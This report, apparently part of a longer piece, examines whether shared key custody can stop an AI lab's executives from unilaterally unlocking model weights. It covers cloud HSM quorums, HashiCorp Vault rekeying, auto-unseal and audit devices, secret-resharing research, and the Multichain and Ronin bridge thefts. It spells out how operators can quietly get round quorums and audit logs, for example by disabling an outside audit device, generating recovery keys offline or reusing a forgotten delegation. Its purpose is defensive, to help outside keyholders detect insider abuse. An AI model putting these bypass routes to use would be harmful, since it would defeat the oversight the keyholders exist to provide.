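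According to Tutorials Dojo's *AWS CloudHSM*, a summary on a training website, the customer manages users and keys while AWS handles hardware and backups. It is less clear what those backups contain, which the outsiders who share custody would need to know. If a backup preserves the users and quorum thresholds from the day AWS made it, restoring an old one could restore a departed administrator's access or a lower threshold.

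The lab cannot change the firmware in any of the three cloud services, because the cloud company maintains the devices. Google's HSMs accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and several of Google's engineers must initiate and verify any change to a device's configuration. According to *Control your data in the cloud by using Managed HSM*, Microsoft designed and operates its service so that its own staff cannot access, use or extract customers' keys. For outside keyholders, this is an advantage over a machine in the lab's own building, because the lab's executives cannot order Google or Microsoft to install altered firmware. But the customer's quorum has no vote on updates, so the outside keyholders have to trust the cloud company. With Vault, by contrast, the lab's own staff install the program, and the key shares do not prevent them from installing a modified version.

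Google also delays the destruction of an individual key by 30 days unless the customer chooses otherwise, and Microsoft recommends turning on purge protection against accidental or malicious deletion. These delays guard against losing data, but a new quorum member can start voting the same day they are proposed. Customers who want a similar delay for new members and new decryption permissions would have to build it themselves.

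### Rekeying Vault

Vault uses an internal key to encrypt everything it stores, and a root key to encrypt the internal key. It normally uses Shamir's method to divide the root key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it. After a restart, Vault is "sealed" and cannot read its own data until three keyholders enter their shares. It then answers any request that its permissions allow, without involving the keyholders again until the next restart. One administrator with root privileges can seal it in an emergency.

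Keyholders replace their shares through a "rekey", which begins when someone enters the new number of shares and the new threshold. The keyholders then submit their current shares until they reach the old threshold. Vault generates a new root key, re-encrypts the internal key with it and issues the new shares while continuing to serve requests. The old shares no longer open the current store. HashiCorp's *Key rotation* explains that Vault requires the existing quorum to stop a single malicious operator from rekeying alone.

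With the old quorum's agreement, the new arrangement can be much weaker. HashiCorp's *operator rekey* includes an example that creates a single share with a threshold of one. Keyholders also need to know where the new shares go, because Vault returns them to the operator running the procedure. Vault can optionally encrypt each share with its intended holder's public key first. Without that encryption, three honest keyholders who help with a routine rekey could leave the operator holding every new share. Keyholders can view a rekey's status before contributing, but the lab runs the software that displays it.

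Until April 2026, people could start or cancel a rekey in HashiCorp's Vault without logging in. They could not complete one without the shares, but HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026) warned that an attacker could repeatedly start or cancel rekeys to prevent the legitimate keyholders from ever finishing one. Since version 2.0, Vault has required a valid login token as well as the shares, according to HashiCorp's *Important changes*, though customers can restore the old behaviour in the configuration.

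The new token requirement keeps strangers out, but it also makes outside keyholders more dependent on the lab. The audit firm, the university and the agency together hold three shares, enough to rekey Vault without the executives. Now they also need a token, which the lab's administrators can refuse to issue.

### When a cloud key replaces the keyholders

Vault can also unseal automatically, which avoids the inconvenience of gathering three people at every restart. It stores its root key encrypted under a key in an HSM or cloud KMS, which decrypts the root key at startup. HashiCorp describes this as moving responsibility for the unseal key from users to a trusted device or service.

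The keyholders still receive shares, now called recovery keys, and Vault still requires a quorum of them before a rekey or the creation of a root token, its most powerful credential. But HashiCorp's *How to rekey vault recovery keys when using auto unseal* calls these shares "purely an authorization mechanism" that cannot decrypt the root key, so they can no longer open the store. Lab administrators who control the cloud key can restart Vault without any of the five keyholders, and all five together cannot restart it if the lab loses that key.

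Administrators may also be able to replace the keyholders. OpenBao, an open-source project that began as a copy of Vault, kept Vault's method of automatic unsealing. *Delay recovery key generation for auto-unseal mechanisms and make rotation authenticated*, an OpenBao design proposal, includes a tool that generates new recovery keys offline for clusters whose keys have gone missing. The tool uses the server's configuration and access to its storage and unsealing service, all of which an infrastructure team normally has. Recovering from lost keys is a legitimate purpose, but a quorum of keyholders does not restrain an operator who can generate a new set of keys alone.

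The manual and automatic arrangements can look the same to keyholders. In both, five people hold shares and any three can approve a rekey. An outsider can tell them apart by asking who had to be present the last time Vault restarted.

### What rotation leaves in place

Rotating a key mostly affects future data, so it does not fully shut out people who had access before. When Vault rotates its internal key, it adds a new key to its existing ring. HashiCorp explains that Vault encrypts new entries with the new key and can still decrypt those written under the previous one. Vault rotates the key automatically before it has performed about four billion encryptions, because of a limit in the encryption method and not because anyone suspects theft.

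This rotation doesn't involve the keyholders. HashiCorp lets anyone with the right permissions start it, whereas a rekey needs a quorum. If the lab announces that it "rotated its keys", it could therefore mean a change the five keyholders approved or one made without them.

Rotating a wrapping key doesn't change who is allowed to use it either. CloudTaser, a company whose encryption product uses Vault, tells its customers that Vault keeps all earlier versions of a wrapping key by default. Suppose the lab wraps a model's data key in March, under version 1 of the wrapping key, and rotates to version 2 in June. An executive who had permission to use the wrapping key in March requests the same data key in July. The request succeeds because the wrapped copy is marked as version 1, Vault still has that version, and the executive still has permission.

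To withdraw that access, the lab has to remove the executive's permission. If it also wants to make old wrapped copies useless, it must rewrap the data key under version 2 and then set version 2 as the oldest version that Vault may use for decryption. An administrator can lower that minimum again, so the outsiders would want to know who has permission to do so. None of these steps prevents an executive who saved the unwrapped data key in March from using it.

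Old key versions stay available because a company with years of backups cannot re-encrypt everything each time a key changes, and destroying a version too early would make some of those backups permanently unreadable. A lab with one two-terabyte file per model has less to re-encrypt. It could re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy the old key versions, provided that someone outside the lab can confirm that it did.

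### If every administrator works for the lab

If all the administrators and keyholders are employees of the lab, none of the four quorums restrains the lab. Each product checks that enough valid credentials approved a request, but it cannot check whether the people who hold those credentials take orders from the same executive. If the executive tells three employees to approve a request and they comply, the device will carry it out as designed.

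Google Cloud advises customers not to let any individual hold enough control keys for a quorum, and to divide the power to propose, approve and execute changes among at least two people, who could be close colleagues. Microsoft likewise describes its recovery quorum as protection against control by a single person. These products are designed to protect the customer, and the company's leadership acts on the customer's behalf.

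Like approval by a second employee, an internal quorum still gives employees a chance to refuse or to tell someone, but the executives choose those employees and can replace them.

Giving votes to outsiders helps only with actions that require a quorum. In the hypothetical lab, the three outsiders can block any such action if they all refuse. The actions they could block differ considerably between the products.

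| Product | What the three outsiders could block | What the executives could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | Unwrapping the data key, if the key has its own quorum | Act through the administrators' quorum, unless outsiders can block that too |
| Azure Managed HSM | Rebuilding the HSM from its security domain | Grant themselves a role and decrypt |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | New quorum members and the refresh every 730 days | Grant themselves permission and decrypt |
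| Vault, unsealed by hand | A restart or a rekey | Decrypt while Vault is running |
| Vault, unsealed automatically | A rekey through Vault's normal procedure | Restart Vault and decrypt |

CloudHSM comes closest to the arrangement the lab needs, but only if the outsiders have blocking votes in both of its quorums. The lab would also have to prevent anyone from wrapping the data key under a second key, and no CloudHSM setting can guarantee that once a legitimate unlocking has released the data key.

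### Who receives the audit log

If the quorum doesn't prevent a change, the outsiders have to rely on finding out about it. All these products can produce logs, but the customer always decides who reads the logs.

Google always records administrative operations on HSM keys in its Cloud Audit Logs, while recording the use of keys is optional. With the default settings, the lab's log could show that somebody granted an executive permission to decrypt, but not whether the executive used it. Anyone with a viewer's role can also list the instance's proposals and download the public keys of its current quorum members. If the lab gives the outsiders this role, they can spot an extra member by comparing these keys with the list they agreed to. But they have to keep checking, and the lab's cloud administrators can revoke the role.

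Vault's log is more detailed, because it records every request to the program and every response. But HashiCorp notes that auditing is off on a new cluster until someone enables an "audit device", a destination for the records. In HashiCorp's example, the destination is a file on the lab's own server, and the people whose actions it records can edit it.

Older versions may not have logged a rekey, the event keyholders care about most. OpenBao's *Deprecating Unauthenticated Rekey Endpoints* warns that calls to the rekey functions it inherited from Vault, which required no login, were not recorded in the audit log and might not appear in the server's ordinary messages either.

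An outsider can receive Vault's audit records if the lab sends them to a machine that the outsider controls. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, once any audit device is active, Vault will not complete a request until at least one device has stored the record. If the outsider ran the only device, Vault would stop working whenever the outsider's machine stopped receiving records, so the lab could not use Vault to unlock the weights unobserved.

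Few labs would accept this arrangement, since a power cut at the university would halt their work. The usual remedy is to add a second audit device, since a record on either one is then enough. If the lab added its own, Vault would keep working when the connection to the university failed. An administrator can also disable the university's device. The university would keep a complete history up to that moment but immediately stop receiving new records. Whether it noticed would depend on whether anyone there had agreed to treat a lack of new records as an alarm, and on how quickly they could get an explanation from someone other than the lab.

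## Replacing keyholders, and why old key shares still work

Keyholders retire, change jobs and lose their devices, so shared custody that lasts for years needs a way to replace keyholders. In a Vault rekey, the keyholders submit their shares to a single server, which can then rebuild the old root key. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) warns against rebuilding a secret on one server to issue new shares, because an attacker who controls that server immediately sees every secret.

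Since the 1990s, cryptographers have developed methods for keyholders to issue new shares of a key among themselves without rebuilding it. The hypothetical lab could use these methods to replace a keyholder or raise its threshold without showing its operator the key. But the key stays the same, so the old shares still work.

### Refreshing the shares

A thief can collect shares of a long-lived secret one at a time over several years. In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) proposed that the keyholders' machines regularly replace all the shares without changing the secret. If the machines do this every week, the thief must steal enough shares within a single week, even if the secret has to last five years.

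To refresh the shares, each machine picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0. It sends every other machine the polynomial's value at that machine's position. Each machine then adds the values it receives, and its own polynomial's value at its own position, to its share. The secret is the value at zero of the polynomial that the shares lie on, and the new polynomials all add 0 there, so the secret does not change.

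In the earlier example modulo 17, the line 7 + 5x gave three keyholders the shares 12, 0 and 5. Suppose the keyholders pick 4x, 9x and 11x respectively. These add up to 24x, which is 7x modulo 17. Adding 7x to the old line gives 7 + 12x, so the new shares are 2, 14 and 9. On any line, the value at zero is twice the value at position 1 minus the value at position 2. The first two keyholders therefore get 2·2 − 14 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17, as before. A thief with the first keyholder's old share and the second keyholder's new one gets 2·12 − 14 = 10 instead of 7.

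This protection works only if each machine erases its old share and the thief never controls a full quorum of machines in any one period. A machine that the thief controls during a refresh counts toward the quorum in both the period before and the period after.

### Handing the key to a new group

Refreshing keeps the same keyholders and the same threshold. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) showed how to change both. One of its examples was an organisation that decides by majority and keeps admitting members, such as the United Nations. Each old keyholder treats their share as a secret and divides it into subshares for the new keyholders. Each new keyholder then combines the subshares they receive into one new share.

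Suppose the three keyholders with shares 12, 0 and 5 want to move from two of three to three of five. The old threshold is two, so the first two can do this without the third. A threshold of three needs a parabola, so each of them picks one that has their own share as its value at zero:

- Old keyholder 1 hides 12 in g1(x) = 12 + 5x + x².
- Old keyholder 2 hides 0 in g2(x) = 4x + x².

They send the values at positions 1 to 5 to the five new keyholders. Each new keyholder doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which is the same rule that recovers the secret from the old shares.

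| New keyholder | From old keyholder 1 | From old keyholder 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 − 5 = −3, which is 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 18 − 12 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 28 − 15 = 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 22 − 11 = 11 |

The new shares lie on the parabola 2·g1 − g2 = 24 + 6x + x². Since 24 leaves remainder 7, this is 7 + 6x + x², so the secret is still 7, and nobody had to compute it to make the new shares. Any three new keyholders can recover it. For example, the first three can triple the first share, subtract three times the second and add the third, which gives 42 − 18 + 0 = 24, or 7 again.

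Someone with two new shares learns nothing about the secret, even if they also have one old share. Wong and colleagues proved the general case, that someone with too few old shares and too few new ones cannot work out the secret by combining them.

### What happens to the old shares

But the first two old keyholders still know their old shares, 12 and 0, and can compute the secret as 2·12 − 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The third, who took no part in the resharing, can also recover the secret together with either of the others. Recovering the secret now takes three new shares, but two old ones are still enough, so raising the threshold adds no security until enough old shares are gone.

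In the last step of Desmedt and Jajodia's procedure, the old keyholders erase their shares and the subshares they made. They must erase the subshares too because three of those made by the first keyholder are enough to rebuild the 12. If the old arrangement needed t of l shares, only l − t + 1 keyholders need to erase theirs, because fewer than t shares then remain. In the example, two of the three must do so.

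Suppose the hypothetical lab, with its threshold of three among five, replaces its audit firm and reshares the key. Three keyholders must then erase their old shares. The outsiders cannot count on the two executives to erase theirs, so the university, the agency and the departing audit firm must all do so. If the old firm forgets, or keeps its share on a backup tape, the executives need only that firm's help to recover the key, and the new firm would never know. The same three old shares would also recover the key if the lab had raised its threshold to four of five.

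The lab could instead re-encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy every old encrypted copy. Replacing only the wrapping key is not enough, because the old shares still unlock any old wrapped copy of the data key. Such a copy is short enough to write on a sheet of paper, so it is easier to hide than a leftover two-terabyte file of encrypted weights.

### What the new keyholders can verify

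New keyholders also need to know that their shares are genuine. Suppose the second old keyholder, by mistake or on purpose, starts from 3 instead of 0 and uses 3 + 4x + x². The five new shares become 11, 3, 14, 10 and 8. These shares are consistent with one another, but they recover 4 instead of 7. The lab might notice only when it next tried to load the model, and if the old keyholders had erased their shares by then, it would have lost the key.

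Wong and colleagues found that earlier methods for checking shares did not catch this. Those methods confirmed that each old keyholder had correctly divided some number, but not that the number was the keyholder's real share. Their protocol adds a second check, which uses public values called witnesses. Everyone agrees on a number g whose powers repeat after 17 steps, so that g²⁴ equals g⁷. In practice the numbers are so large that nobody can work out the exponent from a power of g. The old keyholders have kept g⁷, the witness for the secret, since they first received their shares.

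During the resharing, the first two keyholders publish g¹² and g⁰ as witnesses for their own shares. The new keyholders square g¹² and divide by g⁰, which gives g²⁴, or g⁷, so the shares are genuine. If the second keyholder had started from 3 instead of 0, the result would have been g²¹, or g⁴, and the new keyholders would have stopped.

The new keyholders receive the witness for the secret from the old ones, some of whom may be lying. If the old keyholders disagree about it, the new keyholders can't rely on a majority vote, because most of those taking part in the resharing may be dishonest. The new keyholders have to retry with different sets of old ones until everything matches, which can take up to nine restarts with three of five. The lab could avoid this by publishing the witness when it creates the key. Herzberg and colleagues note that this simple kind of witness reveals a little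 about the secret, and point to another kind that does not.

The checks prove that the new shares are consistent and belong to the same key as before, but not that anyone erased an old share, because copying a number leaves no mark on the original. They also can't show that a quorum did not meet secretly. Two people with the old shares 12 and 0 can recover the secret by hand, without sending a message to anybody else. The executives and the old audit firm could therefore still rebuild the key after every new keyholder had completed the checks successfully.

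Old keyholders should therefore keep their shares until the new keyholders have finished checking, and then erase them promptly. A keyholder whose share never leaves an HSM can at least destroy the device in front of witnesses, but this proves little if the operator set up the device and could have copied the share first.

### Changing the group every day

Some systems change their keyholders much more often than an AI lab would. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a resharing protocol for blockchains, which are public ledgers run by many independent computers that may join or leave at any time. At the start of each period, typically a day, the old committee of machines hands the secret to a new committee.

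While both committees are active, an attacker may control some machines in each. With a threshold of three, the attacker could hold two shares from each committee, four in total, without reaching a quorum in either. CHURP therefore switches to a form of sharing that requires five shares to recover the secret, then returns to three when the handover is complete. It also records short fingerprints of the checking data on the blockchain, so new members can tell whether an old member has given them false data. For large committees, Maram and colleagues found that CHURP reduced direct communication between machines at least a thousandfold compared with the best earlier scheme.

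CHURP still requires the old members to discard their shares. Maram and colleagues do not cover how to choose the new committee, and they let the members agree on a new threshold outside the protocol. In the hypothetical lab, a quiet reconfiguration would happen when these choices are made. If the operator supplies a list of five new keyholders, four of them employees, the machines will carry out the handover correctly and every check will succeed. The outsiders need to approve the list and the threshold themselves, on machines that will not continue without their approval.

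The operators of the Oasis blockchain platform acknowledged that an attacker who broke into just one of its protected key-manager programs would learn past secrets. They proposed supporting this protocol, CHURP, so that each key manager could hold only a share of a key.

### One operator behind every share

All these methods assume that an attacker who takes over one keyholder's machine does not also gain control of the others. Wong and colleagues explicitly assume that the machines differ enough to rule out shared security flaws. A single administrator who runs all the machines is a more serious common weakness than a shared software bug, because the administrator already has access to them.

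If the lab runs all five share-holding machines in its own data centre and gives the outsiders accounts on them, the lab can copy the storage of any three and combine the shares elsewhere. Refreshing the shares, even every hour, does not help, because the lab can make all three copies between refreshes. Ordinary backups would also preserve the old shares after the machines had erased them. The cryptocurrency service Multichain had this weakness because all its share-holding machines ran under its chief executive's personal cloud account.

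Even if the outsiders own their machines, they may depend on the lab for software and setup. Herzberg and colleagues require a minimal level of trust in "system management", which installs the programs and the public keys that the machines use to recognise one another. They stress that this reveals no secrets to the managers. But a manager can install a dishonest program that keeps old shares or sends them elsewhere, or a false public key that makes the other machines encrypt a keyholder's subshares for someone else.

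Replacing a broken machine creates a similar risk. Herzberg and colleagues describe how the remaining machines can jointly restore a lost share without learning it themselves. If the lab's operator falsely reports that the university's machine has failed and connects a new one that the executives control, the other keyholders may help restore the university's share on it, thinking they are repairing the system. The executives, who already had two shares, would then have three.

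To avoid this, the three outsiders would have to run their own machines and backups, install software that someone other than the lab had checked, and confirm one another's public keys directly, for instance at a meeting. They should also telephone the university before restoring its share.

### Making collusion provable

Independent keyholders can still collude. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that with ordinary secret sharing, the person who divided the secret usually cannot detect collusion, let alone prove it to a judge. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy: tracing leaked shares to their sources, and giving colluders evidence they can use against each other.

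*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) considers a hypothetical buyer who advertises online, offering $100 for each share and promising sellers anonymity. To make sellers traceable, the paper's scheme builds each share from two parts. The secret's owner does not know the first part, and so cannot fabricate evidence against an honest keyholder. The second part hides something only the owner knows, which lets the owner trace a leaked share even if the seller has disguised it.

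To trace a seller, the owner needs the material that the sellers handed over and the buyer's program for combining it. The owner might get these from an informant or after a police raid. Goyal and colleagues' construction also requires a threshold of at least four, so the hypothetical lab could not use it with its threshold of three. A larger limitation is that the method only covers leaks by groups too small to recover the secret alone. The lab's outsiders worry most about a full quorum colluding, and its members could rebuild the secret without any buyer.

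*Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) addresses the case where a full quorum builds a decryption program and sells it. An investigator who obtains the program can identify at least one of the people who made it from its answers to specially prepared messages. Ordinary key shares would be poor evidence, because the members of a quorum can compute everyone else's shares and leak those instead of their own.

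The method fails if the colluders keep the program and only decrypt messages on request, since they can stop answering when they notice a suspicious message. Executives who want the weights for themselves have no reason to sell a program. They could rebuild the key once and decrypt the weights, leaving an investigator with no program to test.

Tracing has also proved difficult to define. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that programs can easily be built to escape all the earlier traceable secret-sharing schemes, and proposed stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) removed one of the strong cryptographic assumptions behind that work, but proved an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries.

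In the snitching scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues, recovering the secret requires a very large number of hash computations, which turn data into short fingerprints. One computer can do them quickly, but the scheme's central assumption is that people who distrust each other cannot do them quickly through a joint computation that hides everyone's share. So if a quorum recovers even part of the secret early, at least one participant ends up with evidence against another, without anyone having to find a program. An honest keyholder is safe from false accusations, even if the secret's owner and all the other keyholders conspire.

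The judge can be a program on a blockchain that confiscates a deposit from anyone proved to have colluded. It can also be a public noticeboard, where the evidence damages the colluder's reputation. The noticeboard might suit an audit firm better. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study the same approach more generally, in protocols that let colluders expose their partners with a cryptographic proof.

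Dziembowski and colleagues state that security is impossible if one party controls a full quorum, because that party has nobody to betray it. A stronger version by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) also covers colluders who use a trusted go-between, but it still assumes that no large group of keyholders trust one another. The lab's two executives may well trust each other, or take orders from the same person, but they still need an outsider, and with this scheme they could not be sure the outsider would stay silent. If they secretly controlled a third share through an employee, the scheme would give no protection.

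The design also suits secrets that should stay hidden until a fixed time, such as bids in an auction. But a lab unlocks its weights whenever it loads the model on new machines, so it would probably have to split a new key into shares after each legitimate use. A deposit large enough to worry an audit firm might mean little to an executive who hopes to seize power. The threat of exposure would mainly deter the outsider whose share the executive needs.

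## Multichain, Ronin and Bybit: quorums that failed in practice

Cryptocurrency companies have relied on quorums of separate keyholders to protect billions of dollars. Three of them lost large sums when those keyholders were less independent than they looked. At Multichain, the machines that held the key shares ran under one person's cloud account. At Ronin, a company that operated four of the nine signing machines could also obtain a fifth signature. Bybit's signers were separate people, but they read their signing requests through the same web application, which attackers had altered.

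Only Multichain comes close to a takeover by a company's own leadership, and nobody has publicly established who took the money there. The FBI blames North Korean hackers for the Ronin and Bybit thefts. Those two cases are still evidence about insiders, because a hacker who breaks into an operator's systems gains roughly the powers the operator already had, so if the hacker could act without the other keyholders, the operator could have too.

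### Multichain's 21 nodes

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that lets people use the coins of one blockchain on another. A user deposits coins on the first blockchain. The bridge holds them in escrow and issues tokens of equal value, which work like IOUs, on the second. When someone returns a token, the bridge should destroy it and release the deposit. Whoever controls the escrow keys controls everybody's deposits.

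Multichain divided those keys among 21 machines, or nodes, according to *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*, a review of the service by Lavi_54 and dabar_90 for the exchange Curve. Each signature required at least 11 nodes to sign jointly, using threshold cryptography. Multichain said various organisations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes. Its own dashboard showed $1.8 billion in its care, though one outside estimate was as low as $370 million.

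The Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain depended heavily on the bridge, later told a court that Multichain's user agreement described the nodes as "incapable of one-person control". Fantom's founder, Andre Cronje, recalled "a lot of assurances" about who had access to the servers and how widely Multichain had distributed them (Richardson, 2023, *Fantom (FTM) Founder Andre Cronje Says Multichain Hack Was a 'Big Blow'*).

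### From the detention to the shutdown

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. The company disclosed this in a closing statement in July, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance republished in full. The team contacted the node operators and learned that the operators' access keys to the servers no longer worked. The servers were "running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account", and no one else on the team could log in to it.

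| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Users find that their transfers are stuck |
| 30 May | Multichain announces that it cannot reach its chief executive |
| 4 June | His family logs in to the cloud platform using information on his home computer, and lets engineers use that computer for repairs |
| 7 July | Somebody moves deposits from the escrow addresses to unknown ones |
| 9 July | His sister moves the remaining deposits in one pool to addresses she controls, then tells the team |
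| 13 July | Police detain the sister, according to the family |

More than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July, according to the Singapore High Court. Zhaojun's sister said the cloud platform showed a login from an address in Kunming and a series of operations that moved the money. A few days later, the security firm Beosin counted another $103 million leaving, The Block reported. That sum may include deposits that the sister had moved in what Multichain described as an attempt to preserve them. The Block's *Fantom seeks to liquidate Multichain Foundation to recover assets from July exploit* gives the total loss as $210 million, somewhat less than the two sums combined.

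Like a lab that hosts every keyholder's machine, the owner of a cloud account can normally copy the disks of all its servers. The owner can normally also replace the users' login keys. A signature still required 11 shares, but someone with one login could apparently obtain them all. The keyholders had separate names and shares, but their independence was nominal because one person could lock them all out.

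The bridge also kept running for weeks while no operator could log in. Some routes failed, but Multichain said the protocol otherwise continued to work as designed, so the nodes must have been signing transfers automatically. An operator can refuse a strange request or ask a colleague about it only if the server waits for an answer. If the hypothetical lab's five shares were on five unattended servers, any three servers could meet the threshold without any outsider making a decision.

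The outsiders could test their independence from the lab fairly easily. The university could switch off its machine and ask the lab to turn it back on. If the lab succeeds, it controls the machine and can probably copy the share. The audit firm could ask who pays for each server and who can reset a forgotten password. Multichain's customers had a list of node operators, but apparently no answers to questions like these.

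### What the courts decided

Fantom sued two Multichain companies in Singapore in September 2023 and won a default judgment in January 2024 because neither defended the case. In July 2024, Judicial Commissioner Mohamed Faizal of the Singapore High Court decided how much Multichain owed in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). He awarded Fantom $58,620.55 for deposits that had lost their value and $2,129,250 for coins it had lent to the bridge and never got back.

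Fantom argued that the theft was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control of the assets, and that Multichain had admitted this publicly. Fantom Foundation (2024) quoted the judge's summary of this argument when it announced the judgment, and readers could mistake the quotation for a finding. The judge wrote that the facts came mainly from Fantom and that he was making no finding on the merits of its allegations. The award therefore establishes that Multichain owed Fantom about $2.2 million, but not who controlled the nodes or took the deposits. The best evidence that one person had control is still Multichain's own statement.

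In May 2025 the court granted Fantom's application to wind up Multichain Foundation and appointed liquidators from KPMG, according to ForkLog. The liquidators went to court in New York to recover the money, and that October a bankruptcy judge ordered Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, to keep three addresses frozen. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that the liquidators were seeking $63 million of stolen USDC. The US Department of Justice had obtained a seizure warrant soon after the theft, but later told Circle that it would lift the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers.

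The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis had left open whether outsiders or insiders were responsible, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. By the company's account, the chief executive had been in custody for almost seven weeks when the money moved, so it is hard to treat the case as a straightforward theft by a leader. But it shows that a leader can hold enough power to override a quorum of 11 without the customers knowing, and that other people can end up with that power. In June, for example, his family had logged in with information from a home computer.

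### What outsiders could have noticed at Multichain

The first public sign appeared in July 2021, two years before the collapse, when the nodes withdrew Dai, another dollar-linked token, from escrow without destroying the matching tokens on Fantom's blockchain. The withdrawals were visible in the public ledger but apparently attracted no attention until the researcher Bartek Kiepuszewski traced them in September 2022. BlockTempo reported his finding that $74 million of Dai in escrow backed more than $100 million of tokens on Fantom.

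Kiepuszewski worked at L2Beat, a project that assesses the risks of blockchain services. The Defiant's *Multichain Questioned About Management of Millions in User Funds* reported that his team had found transfers of almost $80 million in dollar-linked tokens, plus 300 bitcoin. Multichain told him that it had used the money to supply other parts of its network, and that users should always be able to withdraw what they needed.

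This explanation may have been true, but the quorum still failed to protect the people relying on it, because at least 11 nodes had signed withdrawals that no depositor had requested. Independent keyholders might have questioned the withdrawals, or at least told depositors about them. L2BEAT's *Multichain*, a public list of the bridge's risks, described the account that received the money as privileged and warned that the nodes could steal deposits if they decided to.

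Multichain replied that an independent, distributed network of validators approved all movements, and that its mechanism posed no security risk. The Defiant's *Multichain Says User Funds Safe in Response to Questions* quotes Michael Lewellen of the security firm OpenZeppelin, who disagreed. "They are the security risk," he said of Multichain. He accepted that sharing a key across several locations was better than keeping it in one, but pointed out that the community could see less of how Multichain managed it.

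Nodes that sign jointly under threshold cryptography produce one ordinary signature. An observer can verify that the signature was made with the key, but can't tell whether 11 organisations took part or one person used 11 servers. So the public ledger showed every withdrawal from escrow, but not who had agreed to it.

Lavi_54 and dabar_90 came close to identifying the problem in a review written some time after November 2022. They noted that many of the listed node operators belonged to Multichain's team, and that the withdrawals had led to the conclusion that the nodes were "tightly coordinated". They could find only about $65 million of Dai in escrow, against about $117 million in circulation. Multichain said it owned most of the difference, and users had to take its word for this.

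Even so, the two reviewers concluded that no single entity could steal the deposits, because 11 of the 21 nodes would have to collude. They warned that they couldn't rule out a coordinated attack by the nodes. Their reasoning followed from the published design, and several respected firms had audited Multichain's code without reporting anything that contradicted it. The cloud account wasn't part of the code, so to find it an auditor would have had to ask how the company administered its servers.

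The last warning came in May 2023, when transfers stopped and Multichain blamed an unexplained "force majeure". By 25 May the Fantom Foundation had withdrawn its money from some related trading pools as a precaution, according to The Block's *Andre Cronje explains why Fantom Foundation withdrew funds in Multichain situation* (2023). The foundation still had about $62,000 in the bridge on 6 July, the day before the theft. Customers had six weeks between the first stuck transfers and the theft, but they didn't learn about the cloud account until afterwards.

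### Ronin's fifth signature

Sky Mavis, a game developer, built the Ronin blockchain for its game *Axie Infinity*. A bridge connected Ronin to Ethereum, a much larger blockchain. The bridge had nine validators, machines that check and sign transactions, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four, so someone who controlled the whole company should still have needed another party's signature.

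In November 2021, the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help. The DAO, an organisation associated with the game, ran one of the other validators. It let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf so that the company could offer users free transactions. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

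On 23 March 2022, attackers used it to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, worth more than $600 million, in two transactions. They had phished a Sky Mavis employee and got into the company's systems, which gave them four signatures. They obtained the DAO's signature through the server that had handled the free transactions.

Ronin's announcement gives two slightly different versions of the permission. In the main account, the DAO had put Sky Mavis on a list of parties allowed to sign for it. In the questions and answers at the end, a list still included the network address of the DAO's own validator. In both versions, an arrangement made for one busy month was still usable in March.

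The quorum had effectively disappeared months before the theft. The table shows how many signatures someone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems would still have needed from others.

| Arrangement | Signatures required | Available through Sky Mavis | Still needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the permission | 5 of 9 | 4 | 1 |
| With the permission | 5 of 9 | 5 | 0 |
| With the permission and the threshold announced after the theft | 8 of 9 | 5 | 3 |

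From November 2021, Sky Mavis could probably have moved the deposits on its own. Its executives may never have realised this, and nothing suggests that they considered doing so. The investigators attributed the theft to outsiders, and the company arranged to repay users, partly with a new $150 million investment round. But the attackers used only signatures that Sky Mavis's own systems could produce, so an executive with the same access would not have needed to forge a key or persuade anyone outside the company.

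The hypothetical lab could drift into the same position. Suppose it has to load its model on new machines every night for a month, and the audit firm tires of approving each request, so it lets the lab's approval server sign on its behalf until the work is finished. The two executives can now reach the threshold of three by themselves. If the audit firm forgets to cancel the permission, even a careful inspection of the keys won't reveal the problem, because the list still shows five keyholders and the threshold hasn't changed.

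An expiry date would be a simple remedy. If the DAO's permission had ended automatically on 31 December 2021, the attackers would have had only four signatures in March and would have needed another way to get a fifth. The lab could also limit such a permission to one model and one set of machines. It would be best not to delegate to the lab at all, since the outsiders' signatures are supposed to restrain it. The audit firm could appoint a deputy at another firm instead.

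### Who could have noticed, and what Ronin changed

The Axie DAO was best placed to notice the problem, because it had granted the permission and could have checked in December whether it still worked. Other outsiders who knew who ran the validators could have worried that one company held four of the five signatures it needed, but they had little chance of discovering that it also had access to the fifth.

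Public records help detect theft only if somebody checks them. The theft of more than $600 million was visible on Ethereum at once, but Sky Mavis, which had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, did not discover it for six days. It learned of the theft on 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, as Fortune (2022) also reported.

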